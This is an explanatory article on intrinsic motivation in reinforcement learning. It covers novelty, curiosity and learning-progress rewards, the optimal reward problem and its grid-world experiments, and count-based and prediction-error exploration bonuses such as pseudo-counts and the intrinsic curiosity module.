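# Curiosity and intrinsic motivation as drives that designers build into learning agents

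## What an intrinsic reward is

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation is a group of methods for training a machine partly or wholly on rewards that it computes from its own experience. The machine might earn a reward for seeing something unfamiliar, or for learning to predict something it previously could not. The term comes from psychology, where it covers exploration, play and other things that people and animals do without outside reward. Computer scientists borrowed the idea largely because machines that learn only from task rewards tend to fail when those rewards are rare.

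These methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Take an agent in a maze of 100 cells with one exit. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are the four moves north, south, east and west. The agent does not know at the start where each move leads. It earns 1 on reaching the exit and 0 for every other move. Its policy is its rule for choosing, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the discounted return, the sum of all rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

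return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an exit reward that arrives after 18 other moves is worth about 0.83 at the start, and one after 200 is worth about 0.13. The agent therefore learns to prefer short routes, although the designer never asked for speed.

Many agents also have a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next, given what it does. In the maze, the model amounts to a map of where each move leads from each cell. Designers seldom know in advance how a realistic environment works (Latyshev and Panov, 2023, *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*), so the agent usually has to learn the model from the moves it happens to make. Many intrinsic rewards measure the model's errors or its improvement.

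### Why rare rewards defeat random search

An agent of this kind typically keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move it corrects the estimate by a fraction α of the error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the state it has reached and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose that all the estimates start at zero. Until the agent reaches the exit, r is zero too, so the whole bracket is zero and a thousand moves teach it nothing about the task. Once it does find the exit, the reward enters the estimate for the last cell and spreads backwards from there over repeated visits. Before that, the agent has no ground for preferring one move to another and wanders at random.

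An agent that moves at random can reach a distant goal, but slowly. In a straight corridor of n cells, it takes on the order of n² moves to get from one end to the other, so 100 cells take about 10,000 moves. Random movement is far slower when a mistake sends the agent back to the start, as death does in a video game. If only one of four actions is right at each of 20 successive steps, a random player gets through about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player earns reward only for finding objects or reaching the exit of a room. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) judge such environments almost impossible to solve by undirected exploration, because an agent that keeps changing direction at random stays near where it began.

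Designers have other remedies. They can write a denser reward by hand, such as one for getting closer to the exit, but rewarding straight-line progress would lead the agent into dead ends, and measuring the true walking distance requires already having solved the maze. They can also have the agent treat actions it is unsure about as promising. Aubret and colleagues think that this uncertainty is hard to estimate and that the method improves exploration only slightly.

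### A bonus beside the task, or the only reward

An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from before it has found the exit. The usual method adds it to the task reward:

r = r_extrinsic + β × r_intrinsic

Here r_extrinsic is the reward for the task the designer wants done, r_intrinsic is the bonus, and β is the bonus weight. Aubret and colleagues instead give each term its own weight and use β for the extrinsic one. In the maze, the bonus might be 1 for entering a cell for the first time and 0 afterwards. Each new cell then changes the estimates, which gives the agent a reason to explore further.

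The bonus also changes the problem that the agent is solving. If the agent is next to the exit, with one unvisited cell on its other side, leaving at once is worth 1. Stepping into the unvisited cell, coming back and then leaving is worth β + 0.99², or about β + 0.98, so the best policy is to make the detour first if β is above roughly 0.02. Latyshev and Panov describe this as a bias that mixing the two rewards introduces into the task. A novelty bonus fades as the maze becomes familiar, but a bonus that never faded would keep distorting the agent's choice of route.

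One way to avoid the bias is to train two policies. An exploration policy learns from the intrinsic reward alone and gathers experience, and a task policy learns from that experience using the extrinsic reward. The agent can then explore the whole maze without learning to take detours when its task is to leave.

A designer can also drop the task by setting r_extrinsic to zero throughout, which leaves the intrinsic reward as the agent's only motive. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, calls such agents "purely creative". In a maze with no exit reward, the agent would still learn the layout, which might help it later if someone placed a reward in one of the cells. When the intrinsic reward is a bonus added to a task reward, a designer can judge it by whether the agent does the task better. Without a task, it is less clear what counts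 as having learned well.

### What makes a reward intrinsic

Psychologists define intrinsic motivation by the reason for acting. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, call an activity intrinsically motivated when a person does it "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A student who does homework out of interest is intrinsically motivated, but one who does it to avoid punishment or for the sake of a future career is not.

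This definition is hard to apply to the maze. Training pushes the agent towards whatever raises its return, in the same way whether the reward came from the exit or from a new cell, so "for its own sake" doesn't distinguish the two. The definition is difficult to apply even to people. If someone reads novels for pleasure, a critic can call the pleasure a separable consequence, and the distinction starts to become circular. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, argued that the psychologists' accounts, once put in terms of reinforcement learning, are not operational and sometimes not even consistent.

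Oudeyer and Kaplan proposed a replacement based on the content of the reward. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, they call an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends primarily on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever those stimuli mean. The agent may compare what it perceives with what it remembers or expected, or compare different parts of what it perceives at one moment. Suppose the cells of the maze have colours, and someone swaps all the red and blue paint before the run begins. A reward for entering a cell unlike any in memory stays the same, but a reward for entering red cells changes because it depends on the colour being red.

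Whether a reward is intrinsic does not depend on where it arises. A student who studies for the sake of a career has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic. A robot's reward for keeping its battery charged is also extrinsic. The robot computes the reward in its own body, but the reward depends on one particular signal meaning "charge". Rewards could not be sorted by location anyway, because in the standard account of intrinsic reward in reinforcement learning, which Aubret and colleagues reproduce, the part of the system that issues rewards is inside the organism even when the reward is for an outside task.

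The two definitions conflict in real cases. Someone who gazes at the sea because she loves blue does so for its inherent satisfaction, and Ryan and Deci list aesthetic value among the things that make an activity interesting in itself. But her reward depends on the colour, so it is not intrinsic under the other definition. Conversely, Oudeyer and Kaplan accept as intrinsic a reward for seeking out whatever is most predictable, though they grant that it will not usually make an agent explore. An agent with that drive might earn the most reward by standing in a dead end and pushing at the wall. Such a drive is hard to reconcile with Ryan and Deci's picture of people as active, inquisitive and ready to learn.

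Intrinsic motivation in people and in learning agents also differs in how it responds to outside rewards. Ryan and Deci hold that intrinsic motivation in people depends on feeling competent and on feeling that one's actions are one's own. They cite a meta-analysis in which virtually every kind of expected, tangible reward for performance weakened it, though they acknowledge that psychologists have hotly debated this finding. In the combined reward formula, a bigger reward at the exit changes where the agent goes but leaves the bonus for entering a new cell unchanged. Results about human motivation therefore do not carry over to machines just because both fields use the same term.

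In a looser sense, an intrinsic reward is any reward that an agent derives from its own experience and learning. This sense covers four families. Novelty and surprise methods reward the agent for observations that are rare in its history or that its world model failed to predict. Learning-progress methods reward it only while its predictions, or its success at a task, are improving. Empowerment methods reward it for influence, measured as the most information that its actions can carry into its future state, so an open junction in the maze scores higher than a dead end. Learned judgements of interest come from a model of interestingness, usually a language model, which rates how worthwhile each task would be to learn next.

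The boundaries between the families are not firm. Oudeyer and Kaplan group empowerment with rewards based on the agent's knowledge, while Latyshev and Panov group it with measures of the environment's structure. Rewards based on learned judgements are also hard to classify. A language model rates a task by its meaning, which Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion rules out, so these rewards are intrinsic only in the looser sense, and only to the extent that the model accounts for what the agent has already learned.

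### From Berlyne to Schmidhuber

The psychology of intrinsic motivation began as a reaction to the behavioural theories of the 1940s and 1950s. Clark Hull explained behaviour by drives, meaning bodily deficits such as hunger that an animal acts to remove, and B. F. Skinner explained it by rewards such as food, but animals also explored and played when no such deficit or reward was involved. In 1950 Harry Harlow, who studied monkeys with mechanical puzzles, responded by adding a drive to manipulate. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration differs from hunger because it is not a response to a bodily disturbance, and he proposed a motive to have an effect on one's surroundings. Daniel Berlyne observed in 1960 that the most rewarding situations lie between the familiar and the completely new. In 1965 he grouped novelty, surprise, complexity and similar properties as "collative variables",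 because each depends on comparing pieces of information, and this is the source of Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then in Munich, turned curiosity into an algorithm. His 1990 system rewarded a controller in proportion to the errors of its world model, so the controller would keep returning to random parts of the world that no amount of learning could make predictable. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he therefore rewarded improvement in the model's reliability instead and added this to any external reward, which is the combined formula with β = 1. He tested the system in an artificial world of 100 states that reacted partly at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. This is evidence that the agent learned its world faster, but not that it would find a reward there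 faster.

### What the designer has decided

Animals' drives come from evolution, while a machine's are set by its designer. Psychologists have to infer intrinsic motivation from behaviour, for example by leaving people alone in a room and timing how long they go back to a puzzle that nobody is asking them to do. An engineer can read the exact reward in the machine's code, but the code doesn't list what the machine should learn.

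Schmidhuber gives an example in which an environment holds red boxes, each with a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes that produce only noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress ends up with the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. The reward formula doesn't refer to colour, so an observer could predict this policy from the formula and the contents of the boxes together, but not from the formula alone. If the colours were swapped, the same formula would produce an agent that opens blue boxes.

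Besides the formula, the designer chooses the bonus weight and, as Oudeyer and Kaplan note, which of the agent's sensors the comparison covers. A maze agent that compares only its position will find novelty in new cells, while one that compares camera images may find it in a flickering lamp. The agent's experience then shapes what it learns, so it is unclear how much of that the designer has decided. Oudeyer and Kaplan set out ten types of intrinsic reward but left the behaviour that each would produce to existing and future papers.

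## Evolution as a designer of drives

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) uses evolution as a model for how designers can choose between possible rewards. An animal inherits its likes and dislikes and learns during its lifetime how to get what it likes, but natural selection acts on how many offspring it has, whatever it enjoyed. Similarly, a designer can judge a machine by its performance over its whole lifetime, while the machine learns from a reward that may be quite different. Finding the reward that leads to the best lifetime performance is called the optimal reward problem.

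### The optimal reward problem

A year later Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in this form:

r* = arg max_r 𝔼[F(h)], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

Here A is the learner, including its algorithm and settings, and r is a candidate reward function from the set the learner can compute. E is an environment drawn at random from P, the distribution of conditions the learner may be born into. ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for the learner's lifetime in E while it learns from r, and h is the resulting history of everything it observed and did. The fitness function F gives that whole history a single score. 𝔼 is the average over environments and lifetimes, and arg max gives the reward function r* with the highest average.

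The formula puts one search inside another. In the inner search, the learner spends its lifetime looking for behaviour that earns a lot of r, without using F. The outer search compares reward functions by F alone. In the maze, F might count how often the agent gets out in 10,000 moves. A reward of 1 at the exit matches F exactly, but adding a bonus for new cells may lead to a higher F.

The set of candidate rewards always includes the fitness-based reward, which gives credit for fitness as the learner gains it. By definition, then, the best reward in the set does at least as well as the fitness-based one. Experiments are needed to find out how large the difference is and what the better rewards look like.

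### Three simulated worlds

The first experiment uses a 6 × 6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The corners differ between environments but stay the same for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent learns by the Q update used for the maze. Its fitness rises by 1 at each step on which it isn't hungry, and eating removes hunger for only one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst (hungry or not, thirsty or not).

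The best reward function gave the agent −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but those agents drank so much that they ate too seldom.

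In the second world, the food is in two boxes, placed in two of the four corners. A closed box holds food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step, before the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, the agent lives for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 as a crude stand-in for childhood. This time the search covered 54,000 reward functions.

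In the version with no food in the first half of the agent's life, the best reward function gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry next to one half-open box, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. A hungry agent was therefore penalized less for opening a box than for anything else it could do. It spent that half of its life opening boxes, and when food arrived it already knew where the boxes were and how to use them. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent had to learn all this from step 10,000 onwards.

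With the fitness-based reward, the agent mostly stayed near one box, waited for it to close and ate from it again, while with the best reward it ran back and forth between the two boxes. Running back and forth brings in more food in most environments, because a box takes 10 steps on average to close and walking to the other one usually takes fewer. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

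The simplest reward, which is positive for eating and 0 otherwise, did badly in both worlds. Singh and colleagues suspect that it led to too little exploration. The agent's estimates of how good each action is start near zero, so a small negative reward for hunger soon makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, and it tries the others. A reward that never goes below zero doesn't have this effect.

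The third world, which Singh and colleagues added in the later paper, is a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one of them. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it stands on the same square. This agent learns a world model and at every step follows the plan that is best according to that model. But the model uses only the agent's current observation, so it doesn't track which corridors the agent has just checked.

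The reward functions in this search had two parts:

r = β_F × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second part is 0 for an action that the agent has only just taken and approaches 1 for one it has long neglected. Each figure below is an average over 200 environments.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
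|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the agent moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the fitness-based reward, the agent did far worse than one that moved at random. After it eats a worm, its model predicts food at that spot, so it plans to return. The next worm is always somewhere else, so the agent gets stuck and eats only about one worm in its lifetime. The best reward keeps drawing it to the corridor it visited least recently.

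Only the ratio of the two weights affects this agent's behaviour, so the best reward amounts to a bonus weight of about 6.7. Unlike the maze agent, this one needs a bonus that never fades, because the worm keeps moving.

### Why the best reward is not fitness itself

In each case the reward made up for a limit in the learner. The agent in the box world had too little time to learn from food alone, and the agent in the corridors had a model that was wrong about where food would be. Singh and colleagues grant that a plain fitness-based reward would eventually lead to the best policy if the environment never changed and the learner had enough time and an algorithm certain to converge. *Reward shaping*, in which a designer adds hints that provably leave the best policy unchanged, can speed this up, but it doesn't help the agent in the corridors. That agent gets stuck because it follows the best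 policy according to its own model, and the hints don't change which policy that is. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, reports a similar conclusion from a follow-up by Sorg and others, that a learner with limited powers of reasoning falls short on a task if it tries to maximise the task's own reward, and can do better with another.

Economists have explained human preferences in much the same way. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people evolved to care about food for its own sake, rather than only about offspring. They answer that a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for an animal, but only the individual knows where food is today. An inherited liking for food lets it use both kinds of information. Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that if people fully understood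 how the world works, a wish to maximise the number of their descendants would serve evolution strictly better than a liking for food and sex. Drives are therefore useful because there are things the learner doesn't know or can't work out, and the best reward should move closer to fitness as learners improve.

The corridor world supports this. The agent with the best reward function ate a worm about every 24 steps. Given the grid's layout, an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked could eat one about every nine steps, so the reward function only partly made up for the learner's lack of memory.

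These experiments are small, and the researchers chose the features available to the search. In the corridor world they gave it only two features to weigh, and they picked the second because they expected persistent exploration to help. The result shows that an exploration drive can help a learner with this particular defect far more than a direct reward can. The researchers did not test whether a search that started from arbitrary features would arrive at anything like curiosity.

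Even so, the results qualify the standard advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which is to use the reward to convey what the agent should achieve, not how. The best rewards that Singh and colleagues found contained knowledge about how to succeed, such as that boxes are worth opening, but finding them took an extensive search that tested each candidate against fitness. Singh and colleagues still think the advice is wise for anyone who writes rewards by hand, since agents often learn to collect the reward for a subgoal without ever reaching the goal.

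Singh and colleagues also conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree, according to how directly the behaviour leads to fitness. Eating, for example, leads to fitness much more directly than opening an empty box does. Oudeyer and Kaplan draw the distinction differently. By their criterion, a reward for a half-open box is extrinsic because it depends on the thing being a box. The reward for neglected actions compares the present with the agent's own past, and it is intrinsic on both accounts.

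### Searching for rewards automatically

Trying every candidate is feasible only for reward functions with a handful of parameters. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network as the reward function. The network reads the agent's whole lifetime history, across all its attempts at a task, and outputs a reward at every step. The agent learns from these rewards alone. Its total extrinsic reward over the lifetime serves as the measure of fitness.

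The method starts a new agent with a random policy on a randomly drawn task and lets it make a few updates. It then calculates how a small change to the reward network would have changed those updates and, through them, the agent's total lifetime extrinsic reward. It adjusts the network to raise that total and continues. Tracing the effect through thousands of updates would take too much computation, so the method stops after a set number and uses a second network to estimate the extrinsic reward still to come.

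Zheng and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds designed to require different kinds of knowledge. In one, the agent had 200 attempts to find a hidden goal, which stayed in the same place throughout the agent's lifetime. The learned reward led the agent to places it had not visited until it found the goal, and from then on only to the goal. Two hand-designed bonuses, one for rarely visited places and one for prediction error, also made the agent explore, but they kept drawing it away from the goal after it had found it.

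A second world held three objects. In each lifetime, A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to avoid B, try A and C in turn, and then return to the better one. When agents first had to fetch a key to open the boxes holding the objects, those that learned from extrinsic reward never opened a box, while those that learned from the learned reward went to the key.

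In the last world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each swap, the reward network began giving negative rewards for the behaviour that had been successful. This made the agent less fixed in its behaviour, and it adapted quickly after the swap.

The knowledge also transferred to new learners. Zheng and colleagues gave the trained reward network to agents with the left and right controls swapped and the up and down controls swapped, to agents with four extra diagonal moves, and to agents with a different learning algorithm from the one used in the network's training. All of them learned from it, because the network rewards changes in the agent's situation rather than particular actions. For comparison, they tried two methods that give the new agent a trained policy. One of these, RL², beat the learned reward in the original setting because its agents already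 knew how to get around, but both methods did poorly when the controls were swapped.

In these comparisons, the learned reward drew on many earlier lifetimes, while the hand-designed bonuses drew on none. Part of the learned reward's advantage is that it was already suited to the test worlds, which were of the same kinds as those it had learned from. The paper describes the experiments as proofs of concept.

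Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, describe a method that needs less computation. They give the reward function a list of countable events, such as eating and drinking, and adjust each event's weight so that the intrinsic reward pushes the policy in the same direction as the extrinsic reward. They report faster learning than competing methods in five test domains, including a version of the food-and-water grid. The method assumes that the extrinsic reward already pushes the policy in the right direction, so it presumably would not have found the exploration bonus in the corridor world.

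Both methods adjust the reward by calculus. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used evolutionary algorithms instead, and searched for the best timing of rewards that he had written himself. The agent receives the task reward throughout, plus three smaller rewards, whose weights can rise and fall during training:

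- agency, which pays whenever an action changes the agent's position, its direction or what it is carrying;
- novelty, which pays 1/√N on the Nth visit to a state;
- reactivity, which pays more the closer the agent is to the goal.

Each schedule consists of 15 numbers. An algorithm starts with 12 schedules, trains a fresh agent with each, scores the agents on the task reward alone, and breeds new schedules from the results for up to 15 generations. Four algorithms did this on two grid tasks with keys and locked doors. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten agents with the best schedule from each search. He compared them with agents that had only the task reward and with agents trained on three schedules he had set by hand. One of these followed the order in which psychologists think these motives develop in people: agency in newborns, novelty in infants and reactivity in adolescents. Scores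 range from 0 for failure to 1, which would mean instant success.

| Reward in training | DoorKey task | KeyCorridor task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Hand-set, human order | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-set, reverse order | 0 | 0.628 |
| Hand-set, equal weights | 0 | 0 |

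The evolved schedules improve on the task reward by at most 0.08, less than the standard deviation between agents with the same reward (about 0.1), and the paper reports no significance tests. On KeyCorridor, no later generation improved on the best schedule among the first 12, so evolution did no better there than random sampling. The failure of the hand-set schedules is a clearer result. Agents receive the agency reward for almost any movement, and it never fades, so they may have collected more reward by wandering than by finishing the task, though Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba does not test this. Every evolved schedule began with novelty as the strongest of the three motives, and none followed the human order. He cautions that this may be specific to his tasks and to the simple formulas he uses for each motive.

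### Evidence that animals have such drives

The simulations show that a drive to explore could benefit a limited learner, but not that evolution gave any animal such a drive. An animal might explore only because exploring has led to food in the past. It would follow from Hull's theory that exploration is a *secondary* reward, which an animal has learned to value because it predicts a primary reward such as food.

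Singh and colleagues review the older evidence against this. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Such behaviour could still be learned, but two further findings make that unlikely. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with food. And a secondary reward stops motivating an animal unless it keeps leading to the primary one, while the opportunity to explore continues to motivate without that pairing. Most psychologists concluded that the motive to explore is inborn.

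This evidence doesn't show what the motive rewards. Mice, for instance, seek out varied sights and sounds, and the preference persists or even grows once they know what to expect, which fits a drive for variety better than a drive to learn. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. To compare candidate drives directly, they trained simulated fruit flies on 20 intrinsic rewards, with no extrinsic reward, and compared the results with recordings from real flies.

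The real flies walked in the dark on a ball held up by air, with their heads fixed so that researchers could record from the whole brain. A simple statistical classifier used activity in one region, 15 to 8 seconds before a turn, to predict whether the fly would go left or right. It was right 66.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

Each simulated fly had a realistic body and a controller that chose among seven ready-made movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming, every tenth of a second. After 50 million of these decisions, Kutscher and colleagues froze the controller, switched off the fly's sight and smell, and put it on a simulated ball. They ran each method for nine half-hour sessions to match the nine real flies.

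Nine of the 20 rewards failed at the outset because, in at least some sessions, the simulated fly never turned or turned only one way. The best overall match came from a method called DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"). At the start of a session, it draws a number, called the skill, and a second network is trained to predict that number from what the agent senses. The reward is high when the prediction is accurate and the agent's choice of movements stays varied, so the agent learns a set of distinct styles of moving. DIAYN is related to empowerment, but it deals with whole styles of behaviour instead of single actions.

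Internal activity in the DIAYN agent predicted its upcoming turns with 82.1% accuracy, well above the figure for the real fly. NGU, a method that rewards novelty, came closer to the fly, with 65.4%. Kutscher and colleagues still prefer DIAYN because they compare these predictions with those an observer could make from movements alone, which were 60.5% accurate for the fly and 74.7% for DIAYN. Internal activity was about 1.1 times as accurate as movements for both the fly and DIAYN, but no more accurate than movements for NGU.

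DIAYN's nine sessions also varied about as much as the nine flies, some of which turn mostly left and others mostly right. The other methods produced much narrower ranges. An untrained DIAYN network run on the same schedule of skills did not show this spread, so the spread must come from training.

The comparison shows that this reward can produce fly-like behaviour in a fly-like body. It is weaker evidence that flies have such a drive, because the movements were ready-made and a real fly might not learn its habits from any reward. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly has one fairly fixed way of exploring, and that evolution favours a population whose members explore in different ways. If so, diversity is closer to something selection favours than to something an individual fly finds rewarding, and in the optimal reward problem it would belong to the outer search.

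### How far the analogy goes

The optimal reward problem gives each part of the evolutionary story a counterpart in engineering.

| In evolution | In the formula | In the design of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness, or reproductive success | F | The designer's aim, as some score measures it |
| An inherited drive | r | The reward, including any bonus and its weight |
| Learning within a lifetime | A(r) living in E | Training |
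| Selection over generations | arg max | The designer's trial and error with rewards |
| The conditions in which ancestors lived | P | The training environments |

The analogy is weakest where it compares selection to a designer. Selection acts only on outcomes. It cannot inspect what an animal has come to want or correct the animal partway through its life. Designers can do both, at least in part, by examining an agent's internal activity, as Kutscher and colleagues did, or by stopping a training run, changing the bonus weight and resuming from a saved copy. This difference matters in the dispute over what evolution shows about whether people can control what a trained agent ends up wanting.

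A designer who gives up these advantages can run into trouble that evolution avoids by testing a drive in many individuals before it becomes common. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's search judged every schedule by the final score of a single agent. On KeyCorridor, for two of his four algorithms, it chose schedules under which seven out of ten later agents scored 0. Testing a reward on many agents takes an engineer a lot of computation, because each trial requires training an agent from scratch.

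Evolution also has no aim. Singh and colleagues wrote down a fitness function for their experiments and ranked the candidates by it, but nobody does this in nature. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation closer to nature. Agents inherit their parent's reward function with small mutations, learn from it during their lives, and die of hunger or old age. Nothing in the simulation ranks them, and a reward function spreads if the agents that carry it have more children. Fitness in this sense only describes what happened to spread, whereas a designer has an aim before the agent exists and may express it badly in the score.

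The formula defines the best reward for a given learner, but evolution alters bodies, brains and drives together. A designer can also improve the learner, and in the corridor world a memory would have helped more than any bonus found in the search. The best reward also depends on the range of environments. The penalty for thirst helped because thirst stopped the agent from eating. Without that rule, the same penalty would send the agent on useless trips to the water. Animals whose surroundings change keep an outdated drive until selection removes it over generations, whereas a designer who notices the problem can change the reward before the next training run.

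## Rewards for novelty and surprise

A bonus for novelty is easy to compute in a grid world, where a program can count the agent's visits to every square. It is harder in a video game or a building seen through a camera, because the agent almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers found practical alternatives to exact counts. Some estimated the counts with a statistical model, while others rewarded the agent for a world model's prediction errors or for a network's errors in copying a second, random network. Much of the testing took place on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most earlier agents had average scores close to zero.

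### Counting visits

In the maze, the program stores a number N for each cell. When the agent enters a cell, the program adds 1 to that cell's N and gives the agent a bonus that shrinks as N grows. Researchers have used both 1/N and 1/√N, multiplied by the bonus weight.

| Visits to the cell, including this one (N) | Bonus of 1/N | Bonus of 1/√N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
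| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The square root in the bonus has a statistical basis. If an agent judges an action by its average result over N tries, the likely error in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A bonus proportional to 1/√N therefore stays about as large as the likely error, so an action that turned out badly a few times by chance gets another try. A 1/N bonus shrinks faster than the error. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that bonuses shrinking this fast cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, whereas a square-root bonus can.

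These guarantees hold for worlds whose states can be listed. In a video game, a single moving enemy can make each screen image new, so nearly every count stays at zero and the agent earns the full bonus almost everywhere.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. The model also gives some probability to screens it has never seen if they resemble familiar ones. For each new screen, the method takes the probability ρ that the model assigns to it, trains the model on that screen once, and takes the new probability ρ′. It then works out how many earlier visits would explain the change. If the screen had appeared N̂ times among n̂ in total, one more sighting should move its share from the first of these fractions to the second:

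ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 2%. If one more sighting raises this to 3%, the pseudo-count N̂ is about 1.9. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196, because a model that hardly changes must already have been trained on many similar screens. The agent receives a bonus of 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01), so the bonus is 0.036 in the first case and 0.0036 in the second. The 0.05 is the bonus weight, and the 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when the pseudo-count is zero.

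Bellemare and colleagues checked the estimates on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their test player alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up the screen for 250,000. The results showed that pseudo-counts are better for ranking screens by familiarity than for measuring how familiar each screen is. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the true number of crossings. But it was only a fraction of the true number, and the ratio between the pseudo-counts for the far side and the starting position differed from the true ratio.

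On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with this bonus learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to a different learning algorithm and tested the combination on 60 Atari games. The bonus reduced the number of games in which the agent failed to score at least 50% better than random play from 15 to 10.

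Training the density model on a screen must never lower the probability it assigns to that screen, or the pseudo-count becomes negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaces the original simple model with a neural network, adds that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. If the thousandth sighting of a screen changed the model as much as the tenth, the pseudo-count would stop rising and the bonus would stop falling.

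### Predicting the results of one's own actions

Another approach is to reward the agent for the errors of its world model, as Schmidhuber's 1990 system did. A world model predicts badly in places the agent has seldom been, so rewarding its errors can lead the agent there. But if the model has to predict every pixel of the next image, many of its errors have nothing to do with exploration. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. The model can't predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high and the agent keeps watching the leaves even though they don't affect it.

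Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) makes its predictions about features instead, a list of 288 numbers that a neural network extracts from each image. The module takes in the observation before an action (s), the action (a) and the observation after it (s′). It then works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns s and s′ into features, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An *inverse model* guesses from the two sets of features which action the agent took. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model to make this guess more accurate.
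3. A *forward model*, which is a world model for features, predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and a.
4. The agent receives a reward in proportion to the squared difference between the predicted features φ̂(s′) and the actual ones:

r_intrinsic = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here η is a scaling factor, and the double bars with the exponent mean that the differences between the two lists are squared and added up.

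The second step filters the features. Suppose the maze agent sees through a camera and a lamp flickers on one wall. A shift in the walls' position helps the inverse model tell a step north from a step east, so the encoder learns to represent the walls. The lamp flickers the same way whatever the agent does, so representing it wouldn't improve the model's guess, and training doesn't teach the encoder to include it. If the features leave out the lamp, its flickering causes no prediction error and the agent gets no reward for it.

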